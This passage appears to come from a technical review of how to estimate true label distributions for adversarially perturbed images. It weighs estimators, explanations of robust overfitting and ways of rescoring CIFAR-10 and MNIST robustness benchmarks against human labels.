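Temperatures across this range give very different labels. With the scores 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 0.5 gives the first class 87%, and a temperature of 1.5 gives it 56%. An error that large would make the estimate a poor label for an individual image, even if the errors cancel out over the dataset. The best λ for the misclassified blends is also lower than the 0.80 to 0.85 selected by the validation fit on real data. The two aren't directly comparable, because the fit includes correctly classified images, but they suggest that using the same λ for every image gives the model too much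 weight on some images and too little on others.

The known true distribution is a convention. Dong and colleagues call it only "arguably" the true distribution, and people who saw a 70–30 blend of a horse and a truck would not necessarily split 70 to 30. Blending also differs from an attack, which is much fainter and exploits whatever the model responds to. The test supports the idea that good settings cluster, but it does not show that the resulting labels are accurate on attacked images.

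Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, offer a stricter test, although they designed it for another purpose. They fitted a probability model to the images of each of two classes, such as smiling and unsmiling faces, and drew new images from each model. Because both models' formulas are known, anyone can calculate the exact probability of each class for any image, including an attacked one. They made 12 such datasets of faces and 3 of handwritten digits.

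Their results give reason to doubt ordinary networks as estimators. On the smiling faces, an attacker had to change an image by an average ℓ2 distance of 3.14 to change the most probable class, which visibly altered the face. A convolutional network trained on the same data changed its answer after an average change of 0.86, which was almost invisible. Most of those small changes presumably left the true class the same, so the network's new label was wrong. The pattern held in all 15 datasets, and training on up to a million images made no significant difference. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, a simpler method, changed its answer only after an average change of 2.23, so the data contained enough information to train a more robust classifier.

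They also built versions in which a tiny change does alter the most probable class. Each class in these versions includes a few very varied images besides its typical ones. Adding a little unusual noise to a typical male face makes it more likely to be one of the varied female images than a typical male one. For male and female faces, the average change needed to alter the most probable class fell from 3.3 to 0.9, which people would not notice. An estimator that recovered the natural distribution perfectly would therefore label such images differently from a panel, so anyone testing an estimator has to decide first whether it should match the distribution or the panel.

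A straightforward way to test Dong and colleagues' estimator directly on these datasets would be to train the classifier adversarially, attack held-out images, and compare the estimated label with the exact one at each x'. This would also measure the error that remains when every image uses the same T and λ, which could not be measured with the blended images.

### Labels from the model's own predictions

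Dong and colleagues also note that temperature and mixing improve the approximation over the training set as a whole but not example by example, and that the method requires training an extra classifier beforehand. Later work has mostly addressed the second limitation.

Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, replace the extra classifier with a running average of the weights of the model under training. The temperature starts high, when this average model is still unreliable, and falls during training, while λ rises. They apply the average model to the clean image x and use the resulting label for every perturbed version of it. For each image, they also lower λ by the gap between the average model's probabilities for its top class and the inherited class, which ensures that the inherited class keeps the highest probability in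 the label. If the inherited class is horse, the average model gives deer 60% and horse 30%, and the scheduled λ is 0.9, then λ drops to 0.6 and the label becomes 58% horse and 36% deer.

So this method cannot record a change of class, or even that x' is more ambiguous than x. Wu and colleagues intend this, because they found that a robust model's probabilities change little when an attack succeeds, and concluded that all inputs near x should share one label. But adversarial training penalises a model for changing its output near x, so the stability may come from the training rather than the images. The same stability weakens Dong and colleagues' estimator, which uses the model's output at x' to estimate how the label has changed.

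They also found that robust networks are more uncertain than standard networks about images they misclassify and images from classes they have never seen. This is some evidence that the robust networks' probabilities are informative. But the errors were measured against the original labels, so this finding cannot show whether the probabilities are right for x'.

Several related methods use soft labels, which spread probability over the classes, but are not designed to estimate the true distribution. *Soften to Defend* (2024) refines the labels with the model's own learned probabilities and guides training with earlier versions of the model to correct overconfidence. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) uses two older techniques. One uses a moving average of the model's past predictions as the label, and the other, called TRADES, uses the model's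 prediction on the clean image. The paper justifies soft labels by proving that they make the loss change less abruptly, which helps optimisation whether or not they match the true distribution.

*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) sets the softness of each class's labels to even out robustness across classes. In one experiment, it moved 5% of the weight away from the labelled class for classes that were hard to learn and 35% for easy ones. If the hard classes are also the ambiguous ones, as cats and dogs are likely to be, their true distributions would be softer than those of the easy classes, but this method makes their labels sharper.

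Since such different labels can all help, better training results are weak evidence that an estimate is accurate. Even deliberately inserting wrong labels during adversarial training, as Zhang et al. (2022) did in *NoiLin*, reduced the late decline in robustness that Dong and colleagues attribute to wrong labels.

### Estimates from a model of each class

All these estimators start from a classifier that learned from inherited labels. A generative model avoids this by learning what the images of each class look like, p(x|y), and then applying Bayes' theorem:

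$$p(y \mid x') = \frac{p(x' \mid y)\, p(y)}{\sum_k p(x' \mid k)\, p(k)}$$

Its training needs only clean images with their own labels, so nothing teaches it to keep the original's class after a perturbation.

The most developed version uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) summarises the procedure. The classifier adds noise to the input, removes it once for each class with the model set to generate that class, and picks the class whose reconstruction comes closest to the input. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) turns the errors into probabilities. If E_y is the weighted average squared error of the reconstruction for class y, then

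$$\hat{p}(y \mid x') = \frac{e^{-E_y}}{\sum_k e^{-E_k}}$$

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) derives this approach by assuming that all classes are equally common, which is true of CIFAR-10, and that the error equals the negative log-likelihood of the image, although it is only a bound. The gap between the error and the negative log-likelihood distorts the probabilities unless it is the same for every class, in which case it cancels out of the formula.

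The probabilities also depend on the scale of the errors. If horse has an error of 2 and deer an error of 3, the formula gives horse 73%. If both errors are divided by 10, horse still ranks first but gets only 52%. The 2024 formula averages the error over all pixel values and noise levels, whereas a log-likelihood would add up the contributions of all the pixels. The ranking of the classes is therefore more trustworthy than the probabilities, which need a fitted temperature, as Dong and colleagues' probabilities do.

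*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* cites evidence that diffusion classifiers resist attacks and tend to make mistakes on the same images as people do. Diffusion classifiers are probably the best suited of the estimators here to estimating the label of x' itself. But each label requires many reconstructions for every class, so most projects would not have enough compute to produce 8 million labels.

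*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) estimates p(x|y) more directly, using kernel density estimation, which places a small cloud of probability around every training image. It then spreads each class's density evenly over the permitted perturbations. This gives the distribution of the original's label if an attacker moves each input at random within the radius. On the number line with a radius of 1, an input at −1 can only have come from −0.5, so this method gives class 1 a probability of 0.27, compared with its natural probability of 0.12 at −1.

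Zhang and Sun calculate from their estimate for CIFAR-10 that no classifier can have a certified robust accuracy (the share of images with a proof of robustness) above 67.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model already scores 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. These figures do not strictly contradict each other, because an attack can miss errors that a proof would have to exclude. But Yang and colleagues found wide gaps between the classes, so the clouds may well make the classes overlap more than they really do. The width of the clouds strongly affects the estimate in a space of 3,072 pixel values.

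A generative model can also estimate the original's label when the attacker is less random. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* combines p(x|y) with an explicit model of how the attacker chooses x', and that choice may depend on the class. This removes the averaging formula's error when an attacker moves only inputs of one class, but someone has to specify how the attacker behaves. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* learns the corresponding relationship from data, by training a model of how the wrong labels an attack produces relate to the natural labels.

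| Estimator | Input it examines | Label it estimates | Can it show a change of class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | x' | The original's, if validation labels are inherited | Only if the new class has a large lead |
| Wu and colleagues | x | The original's | No |
| TRADES | x | The original's | No |
| Zhang and Sun | x' | The original's, under random perturbation | No, except by accident |
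| Zhou and colleagues | x' | The original's | No, it tries to undo the change |
| Diffusion classifier | x' | That of x' itself | Yes |

### Fitting and checking an estimator with human votes

When the oracle is a panel, an estimator should be judged above all by how well it predicts the panel's answers. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested this for the kind of model that Dong and colleagues rely on. It showed people images optimised to make two models disagree, and compared their answers with those of 17 other models from RobustBench. The robust models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

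These images were meant to be contentious, so agreement on ordinary attacked images is probably higher. But these are the images for which someone would most want an estimate. A separate analysis that took account of the strength of each model's prediction and people's reported confidence found only a weak positive relationship, for the two convolutional models. The probabilities of robust models may therefore be an even less reliable guide to human uncertainty than their top classes.

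Human votes on clean images offer a partial remedy. A network could learn which photographs people find ambiguous by training on the vote shares in CIFAR-10H instead of single labels. It could then predict the vote shares for x'. But CIFAR-10H contains no votes on attacked images, so the network would have to extrapolate, and an attacker could exploit its errors like those of any other network.

Votes on perturbed images are more useful, and few are needed because T and λ are the only two numbers to fit. The practitioner would attack a few hundred validation images in the same way as the training images, have a panel label them, and choose the T and λ that minimise the negative log-likelihood of the panel's votes. The target would then be the label people give x' instead of the inherited label, so the inherited label could go directly into the mixture without a surrogate.

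Such a fit can still do badly on the images that matter most, those whose class has changed. If 5% of 500 images have changed class, only those 25 show whether the estimator can detect a change, and the other 475 largely determine T and λ. A high weight on the inherited label could then give a good average score but the wrong class for nearly all of the 25. The practitioner may therefore need to search for more changed images, and test the estimator on them separately, before trusting it with any perturbation strong enough to change a class.

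## Training with labels other than the inherited one

If adversarial training goes on too long, the model's accuracy on attacked training images usually keeps rising while its accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls. Researchers call this robust overfitting. Dong and colleagues attribute it to inherited labels that are wrong for the perturbed images. They argue that the model can fit these labels only by memorising individual images, which makes it less robust on new ones. If they are right, truer labels should stop the decline, but several kinds of label reduce it, including some that are deliberately false.

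### How much label noise a perturbation creates

Label noise is the share of training examples with a wrong label. Dong and colleagues' inequality between this share and the total variation distance, with its sampling error written out, holds with probability at least 1 − δ for N examples. P̃ is the assigned label distribution and P the true one:

$$\text{noise} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[TV(\tilde P(\cdot|x),\, P(\cdot|x))\big] - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

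The last term allows for random variation. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and δ = 0.05, it is 0.006, so an average distance of 0.10 means that at least 9.4% of the labels are wrong.

In the earlier example, an attack lowers the inherited class's share from 100% to 90% on every image. This makes as many labels wrong as completely turning one image in ten into something else. A panel could find and relabel images that had changed completely. But when every image has shifted by 10%, the inherited class is still the best single label for each, and only a label distribution can remove the noise.

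Combining the inequality with Dong and colleagues' lower bound on the distance, for a single-step attack on the true probabilities, gives

$$\text{noise} \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

q is the average true probability of the recorded label on the clean images. L limits how fast that probability changes with the input, and σ_m and σ_M are the probability's smallest and largest curvature within the radius. If every clean label is certain, as in the 10% example, q is 1, so the first term vanishes and the bound guarantees nothing.

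The proof also has a gap, though its first half correctly shows that the distance is at least half of ε times the slope of the true probability at x, minus the curvature term. In the logistic example on the number line, the slope at 0.5 is 0.39. If an attack moves the input to 0.4, the guaranteed minimum distance is 0.02 and the actual distance is 0.04.

The second half of the proof has to show that the slope at x is not too small. It takes the nearest input x* at which the class is certain. The slope there is zero, because the probability cannot go any higher, and the proof derives the slope at x from the curvature between x and x*. But the curvature limits apply only within ε of x, and x* must lie further away, because a positive σ_m means the probability curves upward in every direction within that radius and so cannot peak there. Extending the limits to the whole path does not help, since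 the probability has to curve downward somewhere on the way to its peak. In the logistic example, x* does not exist, because the probability never reaches 100%. One repair would be to assume that the probability curves downward by some minimum amount all the way from x to x*, but this would be hard to check for photographs.

A further theorem replaces the true probabilities with those of a trained model and subtracts a larger sampling term. With the figures used earlier for CIFAR-10 (1,000 balls and κ = 2), this term is about 1.7, which makes the bound negative. The case for label noise in real images therefore depends on experiments and on human judgements, such as those of Bartoldson and colleagues' labellers.

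### Overfitting on a fixed set of perturbed images

In adversarial training, the attack changes at every step, which might cause the overfitting. To rule this out, Dong and colleagues drew 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images at random, attacked each one once using an adversarially trained network, and kept the original labels. They then trained a new network on this fixed set in the ordinary way for 1,000 passes. It clearly overfitted when the attack radius was 16/255, but not when trained on the unmodified images.

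Gaussian noise did not cause overfitting either, even at 80/255, a level they chose to make the test error comparable. They conclude that a perturbation leads to overfitting only if it distorts the true label distribution.

However, the comparison changes two things at once. An attack can make the label doubtful, but it also adds patterns that random noise lacks and that networks can learn, as Ilyas and colleagues showed. A network might overfit to these patterns even if people would give every image its original label. To test this directly, researchers could have people label the 5,000 attacked images and then train a network on the vote shares. Ten votes per image would take 50,000 judgements, about a tenth of the number in CIFAR-10H. If the overfitting disappeared, the inherited labels would be the likely cause, unless equally soft but less accurate labels also removed it.

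Dong and colleagues found less overfitting at smaller radii, which fits the label-noise account. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) also reports a smaller decline at 2/255 than at larger radii. Dong and colleagues also found less overfitting when they trained only on images whose recorded label got a high probability from an ensemble of adversarially trained models. But such images are also easier to learn, so this result doesn't show whether wrong labels or difficult images caused the overfitting.

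They also trained for far longer than usual. The robust test error of a large network rose, then began to fall again after about 1,000 passes through the training data. A medium-sized network's error rose without falling again, and a small network's error fell throughout. They take the second fall as further support, because in ordinary training it often requires a lot of label noise.

### What Dong and colleagues' labels gain

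Dong and colleagues compared training on inherited labels with training on two mixtures of the inherited label and a teacher's prediction. The teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student, so this is a form of self-distillation. The first mixture, fixed softening, uses a temperature of 2 and equal weights. The second, fitted softening, uses a temperature and weights tuned on validation data. The figures are robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 8/255.

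| Dataset | Labels | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Inherited | 47.35% | 41.42% | 5.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed softening | 48.76% | 46.33% | 2.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fitted softening | 49.05% | 48.80% | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | Inherited | 24.79% | 19.75% | 5.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fixed softening | 25.77% | 23.58% | 2.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fitted softening | 26.36% | 26.24% | 0.12 |
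| Tiny ImageNet | Inherited | 17.20% | 15.40% | 1.80 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Fixed softening | 17.86% | 17.18% | 0.68 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Fitted softening | 18.29% | 18.39% | −0.10 |

At the end of training on CIFAR-10, fitted labels are 7.4 points ahead of inherited ones. Keeping the best checkpoint instead of the last achieves most of that gain without new labels. The lead between best checkpoints is 1.7 points, of which fixed softening alone provides 1.4. At the best checkpoint, fitted labels also raise accuracy on clean images from 82.67% to 84.26%.

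The gains also appeared under projected gradient descent with 1,000 steps and under two attacks that do not use gradients, so they do not seem to come from weak attacks. But they depend on the training method. With TRADES, which already uses the model's own prediction on the clean image as a target, fitted labels improved the best checkpoint by only 0.25 points.

Other techniques can also stop the decline. On CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues combined fixed softening with an average of the model's weights over training and a second, ordinarily trained teacher. This combination reduced the drop to 0.09 points without any fitting. On SVHN the drop was still 1.42 points, and fitting reduced it to 0.49.

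### Other labels for the perturbed input

| Scheme | Label for x' | Can it follow a change of class? |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed labels | Mostly the inherited class, with least weight on its closest rival | No |
| Random flipping | On average, the inherited class plus an equal share for every other class | No |
| Squared-error loss | The inherited class | No |
| Flattening with distance | The inherited class near x, a uniform distribution at the limit | No, but it can express doubt |
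| Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training | A mixture of the model's predictions for x and for a more strongly perturbed image | Yes |
| Class-changed examples | The class that people see | Yes |

Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, perturb the label as well as the image, in order to raise the loss. They take a total probability of ε_y from the inherited class and divide it among the other K − 1 classes. If the model gives class k a probability p_k, and v_k = −ln p_k, that class receives

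$$y'_k = \frac{\varepsilon_y}{K-1}\cdot\frac{v_k - v_{\min} + \gamma}{\bar v - v_{\min} + \gamma}$$

Here v_min and v̄ are the smallest and average values of v among the other classes, and γ is a small constant such as 0.01. The most plausible of these classes has the smallest v, so it gets almost none of the redistributed probability. Suppose the model gives horse 66.5%, deer 24.5% and dog 9.0%. With the usual setting, which keeps the inherited class at least nine times as probable as any other, the label becomes 89.9% horse, 0.1% deer and 10.0% dog. If the attack has moved the picture toward a deer, nearly all of the redistributed probability goes to dog instead of deer.

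Models trained with these labels still scored well. On CIFAR-10, under a 20-step attack at 8/255, accuracy was 43.4% with inherited labels, 53.3% with half of the probability spread evenly over the other classes, and 55.3% with perturbed labels. However, the attack may have been too weak for these results to be strong evidence that labels need not be true to help. Wang and Zhang wanted to make the loss change slowly with the input, which also makes it harder for an attack to find existing errors. Two of their models with about 93% clean accuracy kept 58% and 60% under a 200-step attack. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) reduced the accuracy of two of Wang and Zhang's models with similar clean accuracy to 31% and 29%.

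Random flipping is better evidence, because Zhang et al. tested it with AutoAttack. They attacked each image using its correct label, then replaced the labels of up to 30% of the images before the training step. Robust accuracy at the end of training rose with the share of flipped labels. They drew new flips at every step, so the model never trained on the same errors for long. If each flip picks one of the nine other classes at random, flipping 30% of the labels is in effect a noisy form of label smoothing, because on average it has the same effect on the loss as a label that gives 70% to the inherited class and 3.3% to each of the others.

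Permanent errors are more dangerous. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, prove that if a classifier fits every label in a large enough training set, including uniformly random errors, its adversarial risk is at least 1/4. With enough data, many inputs are within the perturbation radius of a mislabelled example, so an attacker can move those inputs to that example. They estimate that the theorem would need about 10^784 MNIST images at a radius of 0.2, yet networks show the effect with 50,000. In their experiments, human labelling mistakes did less harm than uniform noise at the same rate. Wrong inherited labels are also unlikely to be uniform, because attacks tend to move images toward similar classes, so results for uniform noise may overstate the harm.

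Pang and colleagues keep the inherited label but replace the KL divergence with a squared error, as the practical substitute for SCORE. This greatly reduces the influence of labels to which the model assigns a very low probability. With two classes and a probability p for the inherited class, the size of the gradient on each logit is 1 − p with the KL divergence and 4p(1 − p)² with the squared error. Both equal 0.5 when p is 0.5, but when p is 0.01 they are 0.99 and 0.04. If an attack has turned a horse into a clear deer and the model recognises the deer, the label "horse" therefore has little effect on training with the squared error. The same is true of correct labels that the model has not yet learned, so the improvement Pang and colleagues obtained does not show that wrong labels had been the problem.

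*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) uses labels that become less certain as the perturbation grows. The label assigns probability 1 to the inherited class at x and becomes uniform over the classes at the largest permitted perturbation. The classifier can then reject inputs on which its confidence is low. The label's certainty depends only on the size of the perturbation, so a goldfinch image with faint noise and one in which a pineapple has replaced the goldfinch get the same label if the two changes are equally large.

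### Labels that follow the perturbed image

Addepalli and colleagues designed Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training for perturbation radii such as 16/255, where a perturbed image of a frog can look partly like a deer. Raising the training radius alone can reduce both robustness and clean accuracy. Under a strong attack at 16/255, a TRADES model had 19.3% accuracy when trained at 8/255 but 10.1% when trained at 16/255. For standard adversarial training, the same change raised accuracy under attack from 15.8% to 26.7% but lowered clean accuracy by 16 points.

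Their method increases the radius gradually. Once it reaches three quarters of its maximum, every second training step uses the target

$$\alpha\, p_\theta(\cdot|x) + (1-\alpha)\, p_\theta(\cdot|\hat x)$$

where x̂ is the same image under a perturbation at least as large as the maximum. The more strongly perturbed image shows more of the new class, and the model's prediction for it stands in for the oracle's answer. If the model gives frog 90% and deer 10% for x, but frog 30% and deer 70% for x̂, then α = 0.8 produces a label of 78% frog and 22% deer.

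Setting α to 1 removes x̂ from the target, so comparing results with and without x̂ shows its effect. On CIFAR-10, including x̂ raised clean accuracy from 79.3% to 80.2% and robust accuracy at 8/255 from 50.6% to 51.4%. At 16/255, robust accuracy fell from 23.7% to 22.7% under a gradient-based attack but hardly changed under Square, a random-search attack that Addepalli and colleagues expect to preserve the class. More accurate labels would produce this pattern, because the test marks a model wrong for predicting the new class when a perturbation changes the class. Differences of about one percentage point are weak evidence, though, and the target depends on a model that is still being trained.

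Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained on human labels instead. They made class-changing MNIST digits with Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm and asked ten people to label 500 of them. For comparison, they also trained on 500 digits with "algorithm-defined" labels, which they describe as the labels of the starting images. The last column of the table below shows how often the model agreed with people on 100 hand-edited digits.

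| Training | Clean digits | Ordinary attack, radius 0.3 | Class-changed digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Adversarial, then human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Adversarial and human labels together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The accuracy of the labels clearly mattered here. Training on human labels after adversarial training improved agreement on the class-changed digits by 9 points, but it also erased much of the robustness to ordinary attacks. Mixing both kinds of example throughout training preserved more of that robustness. No version matched the ordinary network on the class-changed digits. The study used one small network, and the results fluctuated during training, so differences of a few points mean little.

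### Truer labels or softer ones

Most of these schemes change both the accuracy and the softness of the labels. Controls with matched softness would separate the two effects. Suppose the best estimate for a perturbed horse is 65% horse, 23% deer and 12% dog. One control would keep the 65% for horse but give the 23% and 12% to randomly chosen classes, such as truck and ship. Another would swap whole labels between horse images, so that a clear picture may get the soft label of an ambiguous one. Softness is enough if all these labels stop the decline equally well, but accuracy matters too if the best estimates stop it better than the controls do.

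The comparison between fixed and fitted softening does not control for softness, because the labels that worked better were also softer. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, fixed softening gives horse 75% and fitted softening gives it 65%. The fit also appears to target the original's label rather than the true label of x'. Random flipping ignores what each image shows and still succeeds, which suggests that softness explains much of the gain on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Rauter and colleagues' results suggest that label accuracy becomes important once many images have changed class.

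### Explanations that do not require wrong labels

Softer labels might also help when the inherited labels are correct. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, attribute robust overfitting to images that a network cannot learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks, using six methods and ten random seeds, and examined each at its peak. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The number was 8,979 for a smaller type of network and 1,559 for the largest. They conclude that the cause is limited capacity rather than corrupted data. But a larger network may also fit more wrong labels before it peaks, so the numbers alone do not rule out label noise.

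Their theory shows that robust error can be high even without label noise. In their mathematical model, every label is correct, and the permitted perturbations are too small to erase the feature that determines the class. A few training examples depend on a feature that the network cannot represent. The network first learns the feature it can use, then lowers its remaining loss by memorising random details of those few examples. An attacker can exploit these memorised details on new inputs, which raises the robust error to about 50% or more. Without the unlearnable examples, the robust error approaches zero. The proof covers a two-layer network on artificial data, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

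The same theory explains why some teachers fail. A teacher that is confident about the unlearnable images makes the student memorise them, even if the teacher is right. Lee and Chung compared two teachers across five distillation methods on CIFAR-10. One had an average entropy of 0.06 on those images and the other 1.88, where 2.30 means complete uncertainty. Students of the confident teacher lost an average of 7.23 points between their peak and the end of training and finished at 40.7% under AutoAttack. Students of the uncertain teacher lost 0.53 points and finished at 50.6%. Across a wider set of public models, more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students.

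In self-distillation, Lee and Chung found that a teacher from the best checkpoint reduced overfitting, while one from the last checkpoint made it worse. Both accounts predict this, since the later teacher has had time to memorise whatever causes the overfitting. People could help decide between the accounts by labelling attacked versions of the 5,217 images. If they confidently chose the original classes, the inherited labels would be correct and the problem would be in the network. If they were unsure or chose other classes, label noise would be the better explanation.

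The cause of overfitting was still an open question in 2026. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* explains it through the features that models learn for each class. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reviews other explanations, based on training dynamics, networks' expressive power and particular subsets of adversarial examples. Several of these causes could act together.

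### A procedure for changing the labels

1. Train with inherited labels first. Measure robust accuracy on attacked validation images throughout, and keep the best checkpoint as the baseline.
2. Attack a few hundred training images using that checkpoint and have people label them. If almost none have changed class, softer labels are probably enough. If many have, reduce the radius or use labels that can follow the change.
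3. Take the teacher from its best checkpoint. Check that it is uncertain about the training images that the baseline misclassifies under attack, as Lee and Chung recommend.
4. Fit the temperature and the mixing weight to the human votes, keeping some of the labelled images for testing.
5. Train with the new labels and, separately, with random labels of the same softness. Use several random seeds, because the gains may be only one or two points.
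6. Compare best checkpoints with best checkpoints, using AutoAttack. Also report accuracy on clean images and agreement with people on class-changed images.

Several signs suggest that the new labels are failing:

- Robust accuracy still falls late in training while accuracy on attacked training images approaches 100%. The model is probably memorising, so the labels may be too confident.
- Accuracy is high under the training attack but much lower under AutoAttack. The labels may have made errors harder to find without removing them.
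- Clean accuracy falls and the model is unsure even about clear images, which suggests that the labels are too soft.
- The random labels work equally well. The gain then comes from softness, and a simpler method would do.
- Robust accuracy improves but agreement with people on class-changed images does not. The model may have become more stable without learning to recognise the new class.

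## Scoring a robustness test when some labels have changed

A model trained on better labels is still tested against inherited ones. How much this distorts the score depends on how many attacked test images have changed class. Bartoldson and colleagues tried to find out for their own CIFAR-10 model, the most robust at the time.

### How people did on the images that fooled the model

Under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255, the model classified 7,371 of the 10,000 test images correctly. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of the other 2,629, and 727 of these counted as invalid, as described earlier. The three researchers then labelled the clean versions.

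On average, the three people gave the original label for about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images, or 64%. They never saw the other 7,371. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all of those right, which gives

$$\frac{7{,}371 + 1{,}675}{10{,}000} \approx 90.46\%$$

On the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.31%, because it got 1,160 of the 2,629 right. The assumption makes both figures upper estimates. If people mislabelled 2% of the 7,371 images, their score would fall to 89.0%. The attack targeted the model, so the 90.46% measures how often the original class is still visible. People might do worse against an attack designed for them.

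The perturbations did not cause all of the human errors. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions. If that means percentage points, people labelled about 89% of the clean versions correctly and would have mislabelled roughly 300 of these images without any attack. That would be nearly a third of their 954 errors. Some of the 727 invalid images may therefore have been unreadable before the attack. The validity rule used only the labels for the attacked versions, so it could not distinguish those images from ones the attack had spoiled.

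The rule can also count an image as valid when it shouldn't. Two correct answers out of four were enough, and four labellers guessing at random among ten classes would reach that about 5% of the time. One confident correct answer was also enough, even if the other three labellers all chose another class, such as deer.

### The limit that scaling predicts

Bartoldson and colleagues ran the human study to explain a limit they had found in their training experiments. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

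$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A and B are constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training images. For synthetic images as good as real ones, the fitted value of E was 0.48. A second, linear fit related accuracy to loss as accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496L, so a loss of 0.48 corresponds to 89.8% accuracy.

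They take the closeness of 89.8% and 90.46% as support for invalid images explaining the limit, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Another version of their formula puts E at 0.52, which corresponds to 86.8%. Both values of E lie far outside the data, since the best model's 73.71% corresponds to a loss of about 0.69 on the same line. The human figure also depends on the assumption about the 7,371 images.

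A model could in principle exceed 90% robust accuracy with inherited labels, because it would get full credit for still answering "horse" after a perturbation had turned the horse into a deer. The 90% figure is therefore not a mathematical limit and applies only to models that classify images roughly as people do. Current methods are also far from reaching it. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching the human figure would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what their best model needed.

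### Rescoring the 10,000 images

The model scores 7,371/10,000 = 73.71% when every inherited label is kept. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the test, which raises the model's score to 7,371/9,273 = 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%.

The 79.49% is biased upward. The labellers saw only images on which the model had failed, so every image they removed was one of its errors. But the attack may also have changed the class of some images scored as correct, as when a horse becomes a deer and the model still answers "horse". Such images may be rare, because AutoAttack searches for wrong predictions, but the study did not check for them.

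Suppose labellers check the 7,371 images and find that c of them clearly show a new class. One option is to drop these too, which gives a score of (7,371 − c)/(9,273 − c). The other is to score each changed image against its new label. The c images then count as errors, and the model gets credit for the invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues call deceptive, where it gave the same new label as most of the people who labelled them. These make up 39% of the 727 invalid images, or about 284. Only the remaining 443, which are ambiguous, are dropped, so the score is (7,371 + 284 − c)/9,557.

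| Class changes found among the 7,371 | Drop all invalid images | Score against the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.49% | 80.10% |
| 147 (2%) | 79.16% | 78.56% |
| 369 (5%) | 78.64% | 76.24% |
| 737 (10%) | 77.72% | 72.39% |

Dropping the images whose labels changed hides most of the problem, because the model is never marked wrong for missing a change. Scoring against the new labels erases the model's entire gain over 73.71% once about 8% of the images it appeared to classify correctly have changed class.

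A panel can estimate c by checking a random sample of the 7,371 images. If it checked 500 and found 10 changed labels, the true share of changed labels would probably lie between 1.1% and 3.6%, and the score between 77.3% and 79.3%, ignoring errors in the other counts. The evaluator needs to save the perturbed images from failed attacks as well as successful ones.

Dropping images also makes models hard to compare. The 727 images became invalid under an attack on one network. An attack on another network would perturb the same photographs differently and invalidate a different set, so each model would be scored on different images.

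### What a robustness certificate proves

A random sample of AutoAttack's images shows how often that attack changes the class by accident. A search for class changes can find many more, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with a certified MNIST model. A certificate is a proof about every permitted perturbation of an input. This model's designers had proved for 87% of the test digits that it outputs the inherited label everywhere within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4.

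Tramèr and colleagues tested the model on the digits from their human study. On the 100 digits that their algorithm had altered within this radius, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels 63% of the time. On 50 digits that a member of the team had edited by hand, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time, about as often as random guesses would.

A program that always repeated the original label would score about the same. People gave a new label to 37% of the automatically edited digits and 88% of the hand-edited ones, so the program would score 63% and 12%. The drop therefore reflects how often each method changed the label people gave, not a special weakness of the model against hand editing.

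The proof correctly establishes that f(x') = y throughout the ball around a certified digit, but it doesn't establish that y is the true label of x'. If a permitted perturbation turns a certified 3 into a clear 5, the certificate guarantees that the model gets the 5 wrong. Models without certificates can have the same problem. Binary-ABS, one of the defences in the same study, had 60% robust accuracy at this radius when scored against the inherited labels, but its output matched the human label on only 8% of the digits whose labels had changed.

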